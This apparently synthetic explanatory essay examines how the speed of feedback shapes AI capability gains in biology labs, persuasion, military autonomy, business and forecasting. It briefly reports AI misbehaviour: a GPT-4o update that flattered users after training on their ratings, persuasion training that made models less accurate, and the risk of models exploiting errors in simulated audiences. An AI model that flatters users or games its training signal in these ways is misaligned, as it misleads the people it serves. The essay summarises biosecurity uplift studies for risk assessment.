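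This knowledge helps beginners as long as the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

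AI gives a similar benefit in planning experiments. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with those who used only the internet. Odds can make a change look larger than it is. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, or 2.7 times as many.

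### Novices in a real laboratory

Practical work gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest of its kind. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. About half had only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

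| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' median prediction for all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing human cells, one of the three | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasts come from a survey of 77 people by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The virologists were furthest from the actual results, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%.

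So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the comparison group.

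The trial shows roughly how much work this kind of feedback takes. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. Nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial took about 2,500 hours of work for each success.

The result may be partly because text can't teach manual skill, as both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Bad advice from the models also contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice of materials and method that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. The notebooks showed that 31 had used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt, and that the models had frequently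 given incorrect advice. Only 29 people could have succeeded at the practical part, and 12 of them did.

The success rate at the practical part was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate may be too high, since people who noticed bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

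Models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. This fits the feedback explanation, because developers can score a choice made on a computer much more easily than a beginner's work at the bench. The improvement also suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models could exceed the forecasts. After the forecasters learned the 2025 result, their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

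Evidence on whether heavier use of AI helps is mixed. UK AISI reports that novices in its studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern among participants growing cells and didn't find it. The pattern wouldn't prove that the model made the difference, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

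### Laboratories that AI systems run

AI systems have made less progress at running experiments themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that progress has been most visible in fields such as mathematics, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that also found AI helps researchers less in the laboratory.

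One weakness of AI agents is choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real projects up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they already had much of the knowledge they needed. However, the criteria reward agreement with the laboratory's decision, and a different experiment might have been just as good.

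OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data in November 2026. Tests like this turn old experiments into questions that take minutes to score. Developers could build training tasks the same way, without waiting for new experiments.

Automated laboratories could also shorten the delay. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals. AutoDNA first tests its instructions in a simulation, which can catch errors such as a measurement scheduled before the sample is in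 the machine. The simulation doesn't reveal whether someone is planning a dangerous experiment, so Turner argues for separate screening.

Laboratory automation mostly increases the number of experiments that run at once. In a project OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described in early 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small reactions for an automated laboratory in only six rounds. If each round of experiments took two weeks, running as many rounds as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would take 25 years.

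Biological models instead reduce the number of experiments, by predicting results and filtering out weak ideas. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) describes a project in which Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After filtering, 211 designs (about one in 1,500) went to a laboratory, and 17 of those (8%) attached to their target as intended. Such models save the most time where a large data archive already exists, as it did for AlphaFold, and less where the outcome depends on a whole living organism.

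### Persuasion

Human reactions are slow and noisy compared with software tests. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, their ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and one way of arguing moves them a single point further than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need this many conversations for each version:

n = 2 × (2.8 × 25 / 1)² = 9,800

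But the conversations can all take place at once. A chat service with a billion weekly users, each holding one conversation a week, would collect 19,600 conversations in about 12 seconds.

The largest experiments on political persuasion show how much such data can help. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training after pretraining made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The most effective training used a reward model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, to pick the best of several drafts.

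The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A false statement can change someone's mind just as a true one can, so training a model on changes of opinion doesn't reward accuracy. Developers could penalize false claims, but they would need a reliable way to identify them.

AI can also influence voters during real election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for particular candidates. Before the 2024 US election, conversations with a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

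Developers may not always need real people to train a model to persuade. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Developers could train a model on a simulated audience like this and test only its best arguments on people. But the model might learn to exploit errors in the simulation, as robots can in a poor simulator.

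Chat services already collect many user reactions, but a thumbs-up measures whether an answer pleased the user, not whether it changed their opinion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. The company thought a new training signal based on users' ratings had contributed to the flattery. The model could have learned to flatter from ordinary use of the product, without anyone intending to teach it.

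Persuasion therefore arrived earlier than a forecaster would expect given how slowly people react. Models had already learned to argue from recorded text, and short conversations were cheap enough to provide the rest of what they needed. The models also acted alone, without a human adviser to deliver the argument. But the participants had agreed to talk to them, while a real campaign has to get people's attention and keep it for months against opponents who answer back. Feedback on that is much slower, and these experiments are weak evidence of how well AI would do.

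### Air combat, drones and ground robots

AI became good at simulated air combat early. In August 2020 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final AlphaDogfight Trial, where programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It had trained by reinforcement learning and, according to the company, had at least 12 years of simulated experience.

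The contest left out much of what makes real combat difficult. The aircraft had guns but no missiles, and the programs received the opponent's exact position instead of estimating it from sensors. Heron's program also did well with head-on attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

Moving to real aircraft took about three years. AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and by September 2023 they were fighting mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software across 21 flights, so the simulator had not prepared the programs for everything. DARPA did not announce who won, which makes it hard to judge how much skill the programs lost outside the simulator. In 2025, a program from the German company Helsing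 flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in practice engagements at longer range, where pilots rely on radar.

Armies at war have mostly used simpler forms of autonomy. In Ukraine, a person usually chooses a drone's target, and software may then steer the final approach, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in March 2025 that this software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

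An attack drone, like a racing drone, needs almost no control over physical contact, because it doesn't have to land gently. Destructive physical skills can therefore arrive before useful ones, even though both require a machine.

Ground robots are less advanced. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a Russian position with only ground robots and drones, but people steered them remotely. Ground robots in that war have mainly carried supplies, evacuated the wounded and laid mines. A robot that replaced an infantry soldier would also have to open doors, climb over rubble and reload a weapon, which all depend on contact forces, as loading a dishwasher does.

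An AI system can advise on the use of force without controlling a robot. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify suspected militants. An army's use of such a system doesn't show that its advice is accurate, because nobody may ever find out whether a particular recommendation was right.

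### Companies, campaigns and wars

Running a company yields very few scored attempts. Suppose one business plan succeeds half the time and another 60% of the time. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a fair comparison would need this many companies for each plan:

n = (2.8 / 0.1)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 384

If each company took five years to succeed or fail, the comparison would take five years even with all 768 running at once. Researchers also couldn't tell from the result which of thousands of decisions had mattered. Election campaigns have the same problem, with a new attempt only every few years.

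A small business gives quicker feedback. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and responded to customers, but it sold some goods at a loss, gave discounts and ended with less money than it started with. Andon Labs also makes a simulator, Vending-Bench, in which a model can run a vending business for months of simulated time without waiting for real customers. The skills it learns there will be useful only if real customers and suppliers behave like the simulated ones.

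AI programs learned strategic negotiation early when it was part of a game. In Diplomacy, seven players make private agreements and often break them. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. It learned to negotiate from the messages in about 40,000 recorded games and learned which moves to make through self-play. A real war has no fixed rules, so the designer of a war game has to guess how enemy commanders and civilians would react. A program that played such a game millions of times could become very good at exploiting those guesses.

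### Forecasting as a hard case

AI systems have also done well at forecasting real events, where feedback seems slow because a question about next spring's election has no answer until then. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a separate comparison on questions from May to August, found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

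Forecasts are noisy to score as well. A common measure is the Brier score, where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's average score is better by only 0.01, while the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take about 320 independent questions for the average difference to exceed the usual margin of error. Luck can therefore decide a tournament among good forecasters, but it probably doesn't explain why a 20-point gap disappeared.

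A plausible explanation is that developers can train models on past questions. They can collect thousands of questions whose answers are now known, show a model only news from before the outcome, and score its forecast immediately, even though each answer originally took months to arrive. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way on questions from a prediction market. It became at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1.

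The method works only if the model doesn't already know the answers. Pretraining text may mention the outcome, and even a search restricted to old pages can return one edited later. Developers need questions whose answers became known after the model's training data ends. More of these become available every day, and language models can write others from news reports.

The tournament results alone don't show how much this kind of practice contributed. Over the same period, general models also became better at reasoning and finding information, and a bot can revise hundreds of forecasts every day. Any of these could explain much of the improvement. But forecasting was never as slow to practise as it looked, so its early arrival is weak evidence against the feedback explanation.

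Strategy is harder than forecasting to practise on past events, because a strategist needs to compare what happened with what would have happened under other decisions. Records show whether a company failed after a merger, but not how it would have done if its managers had rejected the deal. An AI system may therefore become good at estimating a plan's chance of success long before it can run a company for years.

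### How a predicted delay can fail

A delay can end suddenly when a developer gains access to recorded data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) identifies private datasets as an important way around the shortage of data for biological models. Boltz, for example, has agreed to train models on data from the drug company Pfizer. Outsiders may not know how much data such an archive contains, so the resulting progress is hard to forecast. War also produces recordings. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of battlefield video from drones, although a robot can't learn to handle objects from aerial video.

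Better simulators and checkers can have the same effect. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies had started selling practice environments by January 2026, and that Anthropic was expanding its purchases into biology. Suppliers pay doctors, lawyers and financial professionals to design tasks and write the criteria for grading them. The criteria replace a slow result, such as whether a treatment worked, with an expert's opinion of what would probably work. This makes practice much faster, but the model also learns the expert's mistakes.

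Abilities that transfer from other skills are harder to foresee. Moonshot's model acquired most of its new hacking ability without the training material on cyberattacks, and models could gain abilities in fields with slow feedback the same way. For example, an AI agent that runs an automated laboratory has to write instructions for the instruments, so practice at ordinary programming helps it do biology.

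Human helpers can make the longest delays irrelevant. When Claude ran the shop in Anthropic's office, Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves, so the shop didn't need a robot that could do it. In biology, the helper may already have the manual skill that the novices in the Active Site trial lacked. A trained biologist needs less help with practical work and can recognise more of a model's mistakes. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually withheld practical details, which would limit its value to novices. SecureBio still considered the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern.
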